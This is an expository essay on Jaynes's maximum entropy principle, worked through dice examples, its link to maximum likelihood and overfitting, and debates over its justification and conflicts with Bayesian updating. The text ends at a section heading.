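# The maximum entropy principle: inference from partial information, and the risk of overfitting measured constraints

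## What the principle says and how it is calculated

The maximum entropy principle is a rule for assigning probabilities from partial information. When the known facts are too few to determine a probability distribution, the rule is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that agree with the facts. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed the rule in 1957 as a way of rethinking statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of gases and solids from the statistics of their molecules. People have since used it to reconstruct telescope images, map the ranges of species and model the firing of nerve cells.

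A die with three faces, showing 1, 2 and 3 spots, gives about the smallest problem the principle applies to. Suppose we know only that the expected number of spots is 2.3. A fair die would have an expected value of 2, so this one favors the high faces. If p₁ is the probability of a one, the probability of a three must be p₁ + 0.3 and the probability of a two must be 0.7 − 2p₁, where p₁ can be anything from 0 to 0.35. The possibilities range from a die that never shows a one, with probabilities (0, 0.7, 0.3), to one that never shows a two, with probabilities (0.35, 0, 0.65). Infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the expected value, but anyone who has to bet on the next throw needs a particular one.

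### From indifference to maximum entropy

The oldest answer is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, or of indifference, which treats two events as equally likely when nothing distinguishes them. *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing*, by Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra, suggests that this principle makes Laplace the father of maximum entropy. But the principle covers only total ignorance, so partial information requires a different rule. Applied to the die, the principle gives each face a probability of one third, which contradicts the expected value of 2.3.

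Physicists used such a rule before anyone stated it in general form. In 1902 Josiah Willard Gibbs derived the distribution of a physical system over its possible states from its average energy. He chose the distribution that minimised the average logarithm of the probability, which is the same as maximising the entropy. Jaynes (1968) remarks in *Prior Probabilities* that Gibbs gave no clear reason for minimising this quantity rather than another, and the procedure looked arbitrary to many people for sixty years. Jaynes thought the missing reason came from communication engineering, where Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had proved in 1948 that entropy is the only measure of uncertainty that meets a short list of conditions.

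Holmes writes in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes found Shannon's work in the Princeton library while he was a graduate student in statistical mechanics, and ranked it as the most important since Dirac's equation. His 1957 paper began six years earlier as a private communication meant to interest the physicist George Uhlenbeck in the new theory. Rosenkrantz (1989) reprints this history with the paper in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics I (1957)*.

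Jaynes claimed that the maximum entropy distribution is the least biased estimate possible on the given information, and "maximally noncommittal" about the rest. "Biased" here means favoring some possibilities without justification, whereas statisticians use the word for an estimator's average error. Jaynes held that these probabilities were the best anyone could have assigned with what they knew, whether or not they later agreed with experiment. Caticha (2012) defends the method in *Entropic Inference*, but grants that when the information is incomplete, there is no guarantee that the predictions will be any good.

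### The terms

For outcomes x with probabilities p(x), the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is measured in nats here because the logarithms are natural. It is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n outcomes are equally likely. For three faces, the maximum is 1.099 nats.

A feature is any function of the outcome, such as the number of spots on a die, or a function that equals 1 when the die shows a two and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is its average weighted by the probabilities, Σ p(x) f(x). A constraint is a condition on the distribution, usually an equation that fixes the expected value of a feature. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but Berger and colleagues warn against this.

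The sample average of a feature is its average over the observations actually made. Caticha insists that sample averages are experimental data and expected values are not. Two people who watch the same ten throws must agree on the average number of spots, but they can disagree about the expected value because it depends on the probabilities, which neither of them has seen.

The last term measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose a forecaster who gave probability q(x) to the outcome that occurs suffers a loss of −log q(x). If the true distribution is p, the average loss is lowest when the forecaster uses q = p, and it then equals H(p). The extra loss from using some other q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

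D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

### Finding the maximum

Let the constraints fix the expected values of features f_1, f_2 and so on at F_1, F_2 and so on. Lagrange's method for constrained problems adds each constraint to the quantity to maximise, times an unknown number called a multiplier:

−Σ p(x) log p(x) + α [Σ p(x) − 1] + Σ_j λ_j [Σ p(x) f_j(x) − F_j].

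The term with α makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero gives

−log p(x) − 1 + α + Σ_j λ_j f_j(x) = 0,

and solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = exp(Σ_j λ_j f_j(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(Σ_j λ_j f_j(x)).

The outer sum in the formula for Z runs over all outcomes. Z, which physicists call the partition function, absorbs the constant α. Statisticians call the distributions of this form, for a given choice of features, an exponential family. The constraints determine the multipliers through the equations F_j = ∂ log Z/∂λ_j, which people solve numerically except in small problems.

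Raising feature j by one unit, with the other features unchanged, multiplies the probability by exp(λ_j), where λ_j is the feature's multiplier. A multiplier of zero means that the constraint made no difference. Jaynes points out that redundant information therefore needs no special handling, since a constraint that only repeats what the others imply gets a multiplier of zero. If constraints contradict each other, the equations have no solution.

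A zero derivative alone does not prove that this is the maximum. Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, proves it with a short argument that uses no calculus. Let p be the exponential distribution that meets the constraints and q any other distribution that meets them. The logarithm of p(x) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, and p and q agree on the expected value of every feature. So a forecaster who uses p has the same average log loss, H(p), whether outcomes come from q or from p. When outcomes come from q, the lowest possible average loss is H(q), and only a forecaster who uses q achieves it. Hence H(p) exceeds H(q) by D(q‖p).

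The argument also shows that the solution is unique. This also follows because entropy is strictly concave, which means that a mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies. If two different distributions satisfied the constraints and both had the maximum entropy, a mixture of them would also satisfy the constraints but have more entropy than either, which is impossible.

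For the die, with the number of spots as the only feature, the probabilities are proportional to exp(λ), exp(2λ) and exp(3λ). Dividing through by the first and writing r for exp(λ) leaves 1, r and r². The constraint is then

(1 + 2r + 3r²) / (1 + r + r²) = 2.3, or 0.7r² − 0.3r − 1.3 = 0,

whose positive root is r ≈ 1.594. The probabilities come to about 0.195, 0.310 and 0.495, so each face is about 1.6 times as likely as the one below it. The entropy is 1.030 nats, against 0.611 and 0.647 for the two extreme dice described earlier. For any expected value μ between 1 and 3 the formula is

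r = [μ − 2 + √(4 − 3(μ − 2)²)] / [2(3 − μ)].

At μ = 2 this gives r = 1 and equal probabilities, which is Laplace's answer. As μ approaches 3, r grows without bound. If the expected value is exactly 3, the die must always show a three, and the exponential form gives that distribution only in the limit.

### Continuous quantities and the reference measure

When an outcome can take any value in a range, replacing the sum in the entropy formula with an integral makes the result depend on the choice of variable. Suppose someone knows only that the side of a square is between 1 and 3 metres. Maximising −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx over the length gives a uniform distribution, and so a probability of 1/2 that the side is under 2 metres. The same knowledge can be stated as an area between 1 and 9 square metres, and maximising over the area gives a uniform distribution over that range, which assigns the same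 event a probability of 3/8.

Jaynes's remedy was to measure entropy relative to a reference measure m(x):

−∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx.

A change of variable multiplies p and m by the same factor, so their ratio does not change, and neither does the answer. When m is a probability distribution, the entropy relative to m is minus the KL divergence of p from m, so maximising it selects the p closest to m that satisfies the constraints. The solution has the same exponential form as before, multiplied by m(x).

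The choice of m remains a difficulty. With no constraint beyond the range, the solution is m itself, so m has to describe complete ignorance, and maximising entropy cannot determine it. Jaynes tried to derive m from symmetry. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a quantity should assign the same prior whatever the units, which leads to a density proportional to one over the quantity. For the square, this choice gives a probability of 0.63 that the side is under 2 metres, whether one works with lengths or areas.

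The reference measure also affects the result for counts, where it is easier to overlook. Strimmer lists two exponential families for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, both with the count itself as the only feature. Fixing the expected value gives the geometric distribution if the reference measure is constant, and the Poisson distribution if it is 1/x!, where x is the count.

### Three uses of one formula

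People do at least three different things with this calculation, and the standing of the constraint is different in each.

Jaynes's main concern in 1968 was assigning a prior, the probabilities someone holds before the data of interest arrive. In one example, an impurity atom sits at one of many sites in a crystal, and X-ray experiments have shown a moderate preference for sites where cos(kx) is positive, with an average of 0.3. Maximum entropy gives the site at position x a probability proportional to exp(0.63 cos(kx)). If someone later fires neutrons at the crystal and counts reflections, they can update this prior with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The prior is weak. The chance of a reflection depends on sin²(kx), which has a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.35 under this prior, compared with a mean of 0.50 under total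 ignorance. Even in this example, the 0.3 was an average over many previous instances, which Jaynes used as an expected value without comment.

Caticha is mostly interested in updating, where someone who already holds a prior q learns a new constraint and moves to the distribution that satisfies it while staying as close to q as possible in KL divergence. The result is q(x) times the exponential factor. If earlier experience had led someone to give the three faces of the die probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, then learning that the expected value is 2.3 would move them to about 0.228, 0.245 and 0.528. Under the same constraint, someone who started from equal probabilities would end at about 0.195, 0.310 and 0.495.

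The remaining use, estimating a distribution from data, is by far the most exposed to error. Berger and colleagues wanted to model how an expert translator renders the English word "in" into French. A sample of the expert's choices contains only five phrases. Suppose that *dans* and *à* together account for half of the choices. If that is the only constraint, maximum entropy gives those two phrases a probability of one quarter each and the other three one sixth each. But the half is a sample frequency. To use it, the modeller sets the expected value of a feature equal to its sample average, a step known as the constraint rule. Uffink (1996) finds Jaynes's argument for that step unsatisfactory.

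### Why fitting to a sample brings back the problems of curve fitting

Once a modeller has adopted the constraint rule, maximum entropy coincides with one of the most familiar methods in statistics. Take the exponential family with the chosen features, and look for the member that makes the observed data most probable. This is the method of maximum likelihood. Writing f̄_j for the sample average of feature j, the average log probability of the observations is

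Σ_j λ_j f̄_j − log Z.

The derivative of the average log-likelihood with respect to λ_j is f̄_j − ∂ log Z/∂λ_j, the sample average of f_j minus its expected value under the model. At the maximum the two are equal, as the constraint requires. Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty (1995), in *Inducing Features of Random Fields*, prove that maximizing entropy under the constraints and maximizing likelihood have the same unique solution.

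If ten throws of the three-faced die produce three ones, one two and six threes, the average is 2.3 and the maximum entropy probabilities are again 0.195, 0.310 and 0.495. Of all the dice in the same family, this one also gives the observed throws the highest probability. Seven twos and three threes also average 2.3, so they lead to the same answer.

Berger and colleagues offer the coincidence as a point in favour of maximum entropy, since a reader who doubts the entropy argument can accept the model on grounds of likelihood. But the coincidence also implies that the model can overfit. Each feature adds one adjustable number, which the modeller tunes to the sample like a coefficient in curve fitting. Maximising entropy keeps the modeller from assuming anything about features outside the list, but it does not prevent overfitting to the features on the list, because the fitted distribution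 reproduces their sample averages exactly, including any accidents of the sample.

Overfitting means fitting such accidents in the sample so closely that the harm outweighs the benefit of the added constraints. Della Pietra and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every observation in the sample has its own feature, equal to 1 for that observation and 0 for everything else, and another feature lowers the probability of everything unseen. The resulting model matches the sample almost perfectly but is useless for anything new.

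The opposite fault, underfitting, occurs when constraints are so few or so loose that the model misses real structure. The same researchers built a model of English spelling whose only feature was whether a character is a lower-case letter. The feature's multiplier was 1.944, so a lower-case letter in a given position makes a string about seven times as probable. Random strings from this model included "xevo" and "ijjiir". With a thousand features, the strings included "there", "was" and "reloverated".

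An identity from their paper separates the two faults exactly. Let p be the true distribution, p* the maximum entropy distribution that someone would obtain from the true expected values of the chosen features, and q the one obtained from sample averages. Then

D(p‖q) = D(p‖p*) + D(p*‖q).

The first term on the right is the approximation error, the loss that would remain even with perfect knowledge of those expected values. The second is the estimation error, the added loss from measuring them on a finite sample. Adding a feature can never increase the first term, but it usually increases the second.

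The die shows how large the second can get. Suppose its true probabilities are 0.195, 0.310 and 0.495, and the modeller adds a second feature, whether the face is a two. The two constraints force all three probabilities to equal the frequencies in the sample. Ten throws of this die contain no ones about 11 percent of the time, and the fitted model then assigns a one zero probability, which makes its divergence from the truth infinite.

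## A die with a known average of 4.5: why choose the maximum entropy answer?

In lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, Jaynes posed a problem that people still argue about. Someone learns that a six-sided die averages 4.5 spots, rather than the 3.5 of a fair die, and must assign a probability to each face on the next throw. In Jaynes's wording, reproduced in Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*, the 4.5 is the average of past throws. Grünwald (2008) treats it as an expected value in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, which sets aside the question of how anyone could know it.

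Under that constraint each face is about 1.449 times as likely as the one below it, and the maximum entropy probabilities for one to six spots are

(0.05435, 0.07877, 0.11416, 0.16545, 0.23977, 0.34749).

Jaynes's probabilities have an entropy of 1.614 nats, against 1.792 for a fair die. Many other dice also have an average of 4.5. One shows a six half the time and each of the other faces one time in ten, and its entropy is 1.498 nats. Someone who suspected that the die was loaded to favour sixes might well find these probabilities more natural than Jaynes's, which rise smoothly from one to six. Another die shows only fours and fives, equally often, and has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Since the average doesn't rule out either of these dice, preferring Jaynes's answer requires an argument.

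### Counting the ways to build a distribution

Graham Wallis suggested the simplest argument to Jaynes in 1962. We divide the total probability into N portions of 1/N each and scatter them at random among the six faces. *monkeys and multiplicity* (2013) describes the portions as stones and the possibilities as buckets. If the resulting probabilities don't have an expected value of 4.5, we discard them and start again. Wallis proposed adopting the assignment that this procedure is most likely to produce.

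If n₁ portions land on the first face, n₂ on the second and so on, the number of ways this can happen is

W = N! / (n₁! n₂! … n₆!).

Every way of scattering the portions is equally likely, so the most likely assignment is the one with the largest W. With 20 portions, the counts (1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7) can occur in about 168 billion ways. They have an expected value of 4.5 and lie close to Jaynes's probabilities. The die that favours sixes corresponds to (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 10), which can occur in 21 billion ways, and the die with only fours and fives can occur in 184,756.

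Entropy appears when N is large. Stirling's approximation replaces log n! with n log n − n, and after some cancellation

(1/N) log W ≈ −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i = n_i/N.

In the limit of many portions, the assignment that can arise in the most ways is therefore the one with the greatest entropy. Since W grows roughly as exp(NH), even a small difference in entropy changes the number of ways by a huge factor when N is large. With 1,000 portions, Jaynes's probabilities can arise in about 10⁵⁰ times as many ways as those of the die that favours sixes.

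This argument is attractive because it assumes no prior notion of uncertainty or information. Someone who had never heard of Shannon would arrive at his formula by counting. The same counting applies to sequences of real throws. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, takes five throws with an average of 3.8. A six, a five, a four, a three and a one can occur in 120 orders, whereas four fours and a three can occur in only five. If all the orders are equally probable, the first result is 24 times as probable as the second.

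### How tightly long sequences concentrate

Jaynes's concentration theorem covers all sequences of N throws whose average is exactly 4.5. For each sequence, ΔH is the amount by which the entropy of its six face frequencies falls short of the maximum, 1.614. The theorem states that, across these sequences, 2NΔH approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of squares of four independent standard normal variables. There are four degrees of freedom because the six frequencies must add up to 1 and give an average of 4.5, which removes two.

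Jaynes (1989) recalls in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, written ten years before the 1989 reprint, that he found the connection by chance. While rechecking an old computer program on a record of real dice throws, he noticed that NΔH was in every case half the chi-squared value he had already published.

The reason is fairly simple. For frequencies f that satisfy the constraint, the shortfall equals the KL divergence D(f‖p), where p is the maximum entropy distribution. When f is close to p,

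2N D(f‖p) ≈ N Σ (f_i − p_i)² / p_i,

which is the statistic that statisticians use to test whether frequencies fit a set of probabilities. The number of sequences with frequencies f falls off as exp(−NΔH), so it traces a bell curve around p in each of the four directions in which the frequencies can still vary.

With four degrees of freedom, the fraction of sequences whose entropy falls more than d below the maximum is about (1 + Nd) exp(−Nd). For N = 1,000, 95 percent of the admissible sequences have entropies between 1.609 and 1.614 nats, and all but about one in ten thousand lie above 1.602. The die that favours sixes has an entropy of 1.498 nats, far below this range.

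Some concentration is visible even in tiny cases. In *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, Oikonomou and Grünwald (2015) list the 243 ways of putting five balls into three bins with no constraint. These produce 21 different sets of frequencies, and the six with the highest entropy account for more than half of the 243 ways. Their main bounds hold for a finite number of throws, whereas the older theorems described only a limit. They also allow the constraint to hold within a tolerance, because an exact constraint can be impossible to meet. For example, two frequencies can add up to 1/137 only if the number of throws is a multiple of 137. But if the tolerance is too large relative to the desired accuracy of the frequencies, concentration may fail.

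Another version of the theorem concerns a single throw, which is closer to the question Jaynes asked. Suppose a fair die is thrown N times and the average happens to be 4.5. As N grows, the probabilities for the first throw, given that average, approach the maximum entropy probabilities. Van Campenhout and Cover proved this in 1981. Grünwald extends the result to the first m throws, provided m becomes a negligible fraction of N.

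Jaynes made his prediction about frequencies on the condition that the analysis includes "all the constraints actually operating in the random experiment". Grünwald shows why this condition matters by adding the information that fours and fives each have a probability of one half. The expected value is still 4.5, but the new constraint excludes the vast majority of the sequences that satisfied the old one, and the remaining sequences concentrate around a completely different distribution. So the concentration theorem does not establish that a real die will show Jaynes's frequencies. Jaynes accepted this, and even held that the principle is most useful when observed frequencies differ from its predictions, because the difference points to a constraint that the analyst has missed.

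### Why should every sequence count equally?

Wallis's argument gives equal weight to every way of scattering the portions, and the concentration theorem gives equal weight to every sequence. *What is the question that MaxEnt answers?* (2000) proves that maximum entropy is the limiting case of looking for the most probable frequencies when a uniform source generates the outcomes, which for a die means that the die is fair. But a fair die has less than one chance in 10⁷⁸ of averaging 4.5 or more over a thousand throws, so an average of 4.5 over that many throws is overwhelming evidence against the equal weighting.

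Defenders can reply that equal weights describe ignorance rather than a physical die. Before the average is known, there is no reason to expect one sequence more than another. I find this less decisive than it sounds, because there is more than one natural way to describe ignorance.

Someone who knows nothing about a die might instead treat every possible set of six probabilities as equally likely. All sets of counts are then equally probable. In 20 throws, for example, ten fours and ten fives are as probable as counts of (1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7) for faces one to six, which are close to Jaynes's maximum entropy answer.

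Averaging in this way over all dice with an expected value of 4.5 has only a modest effect on the next throw, giving probabilities of about (0.062, 0.078, 0.103, 0.153, 0.261, 0.342), close to Jaynes's. The effect on long-run predictions is much larger. Equal weights on sequences imply that sixes will make up 35 percent of a thousand throws, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Equal weights on dice give 34 percent, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. The sharp concentration therefore comes from weighting sequences equally, and the average alone does not justify it.

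Other Bayesian treatments give different answers. Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, solved Jaynes's problem by classical Bayesian estimation. His answers "depart radically" from maximum entropy, and he considered them much more probable. Grünwald's theorems also cover sources that favour some faces from the start. Frequencies then concentrate around the distribution with the known average that is closest to the source in KL divergence, so the answer depends on the starting point. The counting arguments are strong for someone with good reason to start from equal weights, but they don't justify that starting point.

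### Axioms for consistent inference

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to avoid counting altogether. They asked what conditions any reasonable rule for turning constraints into probabilities should meet, and argued that only maximum entropy meets them. Shannon had placed conditions on a measure of uncertainty, whereas theirs apply to the inference. Korbel lists four:

- The rule should give a single answer.
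- A change of coordinates should make no difference. For a die, relabelling the faces should only relabel the probabilities.
- It should not matter whether someone treats separate subsets of outcomes one at a time or together. Information that concerns only the odd faces should not alter the relative probabilities of the even ones.
- It should not matter whether someone treats independent systems one at a time or together. Information about one die should not change the probabilities for another.

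*Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) explains that the first three conditions narrow the choice to rules that maximise a sum with one term for each outcome. The condition on independent systems is supposed to give each term the form −p log p.

Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská reached a similar result in 1990 from principles of common-sense reasoning. One of their principles is that information about an unrelated subject should not affect a belief. In *Common sense and maximum entropy* (1998), Paris argued that a single principle was enough, namely that essentially similar problems should have essentially similar solutions. He called the setting of the result "rather narrow".

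These theorems have an advantage over the counting arguments, since they apply to events that nobody could repeat. But Uffink attacked the uniqueness claims in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995). He concluded that the proofs are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The reasonable part of the conditions, he showed, also permits rules that maximise

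U_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

for any positive q. The logarithm of this quantity is the Rényi entropy. Another increasing function of it is the Tsallis entropy, (Σ p_i^q − 1)/(1 − q), so for the same q and the same constraints the two lead to the same probabilities. Shannon's entropy is the limit as q approaches 1.

An example with two coins shows where the proof goes wrong. Suppose someone knows only that each coin has a 0.7 probability of heads. Maximising Shannon's entropy gives two heads a probability of 0.49, each mixed result 0.21, and two tails 0.09. These are the products of the separate probabilities, so the coins are independent. With q = 2, the probabilities become 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, in the same order. Each coin still has a 0.7 probability of heads, as it would if treated alone, and in that sense the rule is consistent. But the coins are no longer independent, because if the first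 shows tails, the probability that the second shows heads rises to 0.83.

Shore and Johnson's stated condition concerns only the separate probabilities, and the rule with q = 2 satisfies it. Their proof used a stronger condition, that the joint probabilities must be products of the separate ones. Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2023), in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, call this stronger condition a hidden and inadvertent assumption.

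### The dispute over rival entropies

Physicists have disagreed for more than a decade about which of the two conditions is right. Steve Pressé and his collaborators defend the stronger one and argue that entropies such as Tsallis's introduce biases that the data do not warrant. Constantino Tsallis replied that this reading of the axioms is unsuitable for strongly correlated systems. In a related exchange, Thomas Oikonomou and Baris Bagci argued that Rényi entropy violates the axioms, but *Comment on "Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data"* (2019) found no violation.

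Korbel favours the broader family. He argues that requiring independence adds the information that there are no correlations, which someone who knows only the separate probabilities does not have. This is a fair criticism of the theorem but a weaker argument for any particular rival, since every complete answer must specify how the coins behave jointly. The rule with q = 2, unlike the product, which makes the coins independent, implies that they tend to disagree, and by a definite amount that nobody could learn from the two 0.7s alone.

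Rival entropies make more sense when someone knows something about how a system is put together. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, offer a guide to when researchers should give up Shannon's form. Their test concerns how fast the effective number of configurations grows with the size of a system. If the joint probabilities of separate parts are always products, then the number for a combined system is the product of the numbers for its parts:

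W(N + M) = W(N) W(M).

Only exponential growth satisfies this equation. For slower or faster growth, they recommend the generalised family. Korbel gives examples of both. If a random walker takes new steps less and less often, the number of paths it can explore may grow only as a power of time. If coins can also stick together in groups, the number of configurations grows roughly as nⁿ.

This difficulty does not arise for throws of a die, because n independent throws have 6ⁿ possible sequences. Korbel derives entropies from the number of configurations that produce each set of frequencies. For independent trials, that number is the W of Wallis's argument, so his method also yields Shannon's formula. Other systems have different counts and therefore different entropies.

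Anyone who leaves Shannon's entropy behind must also choose q, and the choice matters. With q = 2, the probabilities for the Brandeis die rise in a straight line:

(0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252, 0.310).

Rolling a one is less than half as likely as in Jaynes's answer. Somazzi and Garlaschelli propose learning q from data, and add an axiom that rules out inferring q from a completely uninformative uniform distribution. Ferro and colleagues report that Rényi's entropy is the only one in the family that keeps maximum entropy consistent with maximum likelihood. Neither approach helps someone who knows only that the average is 4.5.

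### Guarding against the worst case

The remaining argument treats the choice of probabilities as a move in a game. Flemming Topsøe analysed the game in 1979, and Grünwald and Philip Dawid generalised it in 2004. Doyle gives a short proof in *Why maximize entropy?* (1982).

A forecaster announces probabilities p for the six faces. An opponent then chooses the die's true probabilities q, which can be any distribution with an expected value of 4.5. The die lands on face x, and the forecaster's loss is −log p(x). The forecaster wants to minimize the average loss under the worst possible q.

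As in Strimmer's proof, the maximum entropy forecaster pays the same on average whichever q the opponent chooses. For this die the amount is

log Z − 4.5λ ≈ 1.614,

with λ ≈ 0.371 and log Z ≈ 3.283. Now suppose that the forecaster announces something else. The opponent can respond by choosing the maximum entropy distribution as the truth, and the average payment is then 1.614 plus the KL divergence of the announced probabilities from it. So no other forecast can guarantee a loss as low as 1.614.

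| Forecast for one to six spots | Worst average log loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1.614 |
| Fair die | 1.792 |
| Straight line, from q = 2 | 1.942 |
| Half sixes, one tenth each for the rest | 2.303 |
| Fours and fives only | infinite |

The table includes the fair die, even though it breaks the constraint, because the forecaster doesn't have to choose from the same set as the opponent. Doyle at first required this, then realised that the restriction was unnecessary. A forecaster who ignores the 4.5 and announces equal probabilities has a better guarantee than one who bets on a die that favours sixes.

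In *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Williamson and Landes (2013) apply this kind of reasoning to belief in general. Objective Bayesians hold that degrees of belief should be probabilities, match the evidence about physical chances, and otherwise be sufficiently even-handed between possibilities. Philosophers usually defend these norms separately, but Williamson and Landes derive all three from the aim of minimising worst-case expected loss.

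Much of the argument depends on using the logarithm. Doyle worried that someone could have rigged the game to produce maximum entropy, since any point is the maximum of some function. He gave two reasons for the log. The first is that surprises at independent events should add up. The second, which Rosenkrantz suggested to him, is that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities should do best by announcing them. This second reason singles out the log only if the payment is allowed to depend only on the probability given to the face that comes up.

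A common alternative is squared loss, which weather forecasters use. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the result over all the faces, counting the face that comes up as 1 and the others as 0. It also rewards honest forecasts. Under squared loss, however, the straight-line probabilities that q = 2 produced have the lowest worst-case average loss, 0.776, compared with 0.823 for Jaynes's answer. Grünwald and Dawid show that, in general, each loss function has its own entropy, which the forecaster should maximise. The dispute over which entropy to use is therefore a dispute over how to score errors. Log loss suits data compression because −log p(x) is, apart from rounding, the length of the code for x.

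Planning for the worst case is also a choice. If the die shows a six half the time, a forecaster who guessed this loses 1.498 nats per throw on average, less than the 1.614 that maximum entropy guarantees. Someone who knew a lot about cheats might reasonably risk that guess.

The case for maximum entropy is also limited when the forecaster predicts a whole sequence of throws and knows in advance what its averages will be. Grünwald proves that maximum entropy still gives the best guarantee for the average loss per throw. It also gives the best guarantee for the total loss when there are one or two constraints. With three or more, some other forecasts consistently achieve a lower total loss, though their advantage per throw shrinks to zero as the sequence grows.

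### If the average is not 4.5

All four arguments assume that the average is 4.5. Wallis's procedure discards every assignment with a different expected value, and the concentration theorem covers only sequences with exactly that average. Shore and Johnson's axioms concern how to use a constraint after accepting it, and the opponent in the game is not allowed to violate the constraint.

A small error in the average can shift the entropy by much more than the width of its 95 percent range. If a thousand throws average 4.4 instead of 4.5, the range that contains the entropies of 95 percent of the sequences moves from 1.609–1.614 nats to 1.644–1.649 nats, a shift of about seven times its width.

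The guarantee in the game also no longer holds, because the forecaster's average loss is 3.283 − 0.371μ, where μ is the true expected value, and so rises as μ falls. If the die is fair, the maximum entropy forecaster loses an average of 1.985 nats per throw, more than the 1.792 lost by someone who didn't know about the 4.5 and announced equal probabilities. Caticha warns, in discussing the method's pitfalls, that "MaxEnt cannot fix flawed information".

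## Learning that a roll was odd: conflicts with Bayesian updating

Even when an average is exactly right, maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard way of learning from evidence. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld gave an example in 1986. Someone knows that a six-sided die has an expected value of 3.5 and uses maximum entropy to give each face a probability of one sixth. A friend then throws the die out of sight and reports only that the number was odd.

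Bayes' theorem handles this by conditioning, which means ruling out the even faces and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to one. One, three and five each get 1/3, and the expected value drops to 3. But someone could also treat the report as one more constraint and maximise entropy again, keeping the expected value at 3.5. The probabilities of one, three and five are then

(0.216, 0.318, 0.466).

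Seidenfeld's condition for the two methods to agree is that the conditioned probabilities still satisfy the old constraints. Conditioning does not change the multipliers, so the remaining probabilities stay proportional to exp(Σ λ_j f_j(x)). Maximising entropy again gives probabilities of the same form but adjusts the multipliers to satisfy the constraints, so the result is the same if the conditioned probabilities already satisfy them. For example, if the friend reports that the roll was a two or a five, both methods give each face probability 1/2, and the expected value is still 3.5. If the friend reports that it was a one or a two, conditioning also gives each face 1/2, but maximising entropy under the old constraint is impossible because no distribution over those two faces has an expected value of 3.5.

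That last case suggests a reply to Seidenfeld's example. A fair die averages 3.5, but its odd rolls average 3, so someone who learns that a roll was odd has no reason to keep expecting 3.5. The second calculation keeps a constraint that no longer holds. This reply seems good, but it requires users of maximum entropy to know when each constraint stops holding, and they cannot work this out from the formula.

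### Waiting to hear the average

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had found a deeper conflict in 1971, which arises before any constraint arrives. Suppose we know nothing about a three-faced die except that someone will soon tell us its expected value μ. For now, each face has a probability of 1/3. Once we hear μ, the maximum entropy probability of a two will be

r / (1 + r + r²) = 1 / (1 + r + 1/r),

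where r is again the ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring faces. Since r + 1/r is at least 2, and equals 2 only when r = 1, the probability of a two can never exceed 1/3. It reaches 1/3 only if μ is exactly 2. At μ = 2.3 it is 0.310, and at 1.5 or 2.5 it is 0.268.

Probability theory requires today's probability of a two to be the average of the probabilities we would hold after learning each possible μ, weighted by how likely we think each μ is. If none of those probabilities is above 1/3, their average can equal 1/3 only if all the weight is on μ = 2. So someone who claims to know nothing about the die must be certain that its expected value is 2. Someone who thought every μ between 1 and 3 equally likely should instead assign a probability of 0.236 to a two.

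Friedman and Shimony's example was a physical system with known energy levels, where the same reasoning requires certainty that the temperature is infinite. Their proof required one level to equal the average of all the levels, so it did not cover an ordinary die, which has no face with 3.5 spots. Shimony's *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973) removed this restriction. After we hear μ, the probability of a face with t spots is exp(λt)/Z. As a function of t, this curves upwards unless λ is zero, and so does any average of such curves. Such a curve can take the same value at two points but not at three, so equal probabilities for three or more faces require certainty that λ is zero.

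The earliest defenders of Jaynes argued that the certainty was harmless. Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, observed that having no reason to prefer any value leads to the same distribution as being told that the expected value is the middle one. They concluded that the two statements "say the same thing". Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that being told the expected value is positive information, whereas having no reason to prefer any value is not. The objection applies even if the two statements lead to the same distribution, because learning μ can lower the probability of a two but never raise it, which means the probability was too high beforehand.

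Gage and Hestenes argued that equal probabilities imply an expected value of 2, and therefore a probability of one that the expected value is 2. Friedman rejected the second step, since we can expect two spots today and still think it likely that we will discover the die is loaded. If Gage and Hestenes were right, it is hard to see how evidence could ever change an expected value. Supposing that we will learn only a range for μ doesn't help, because maximum entropy then picks the point in the range closest to 2, and the probability of rolling a two still cannot rise.

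The physicist Art Hobson called the certainty reasonable, provided that the data do not link one throw to another. Shimony replied that describing a die as a cube with numbered sides leaves open where its centre of mass is. A displaced centre of mass favours the opposite face, so someone who claimed ignorance but was certain of the long-run average would, strangely, be giving zero probability to most of the places where the centre of mass could be. Hobson had also applied maximum entropy to whole sequences of throws, which makes the throws independent, so a thousand sixes in a row would not change the probabilities for the next throw.

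### Jaynes's reply and Caticha's

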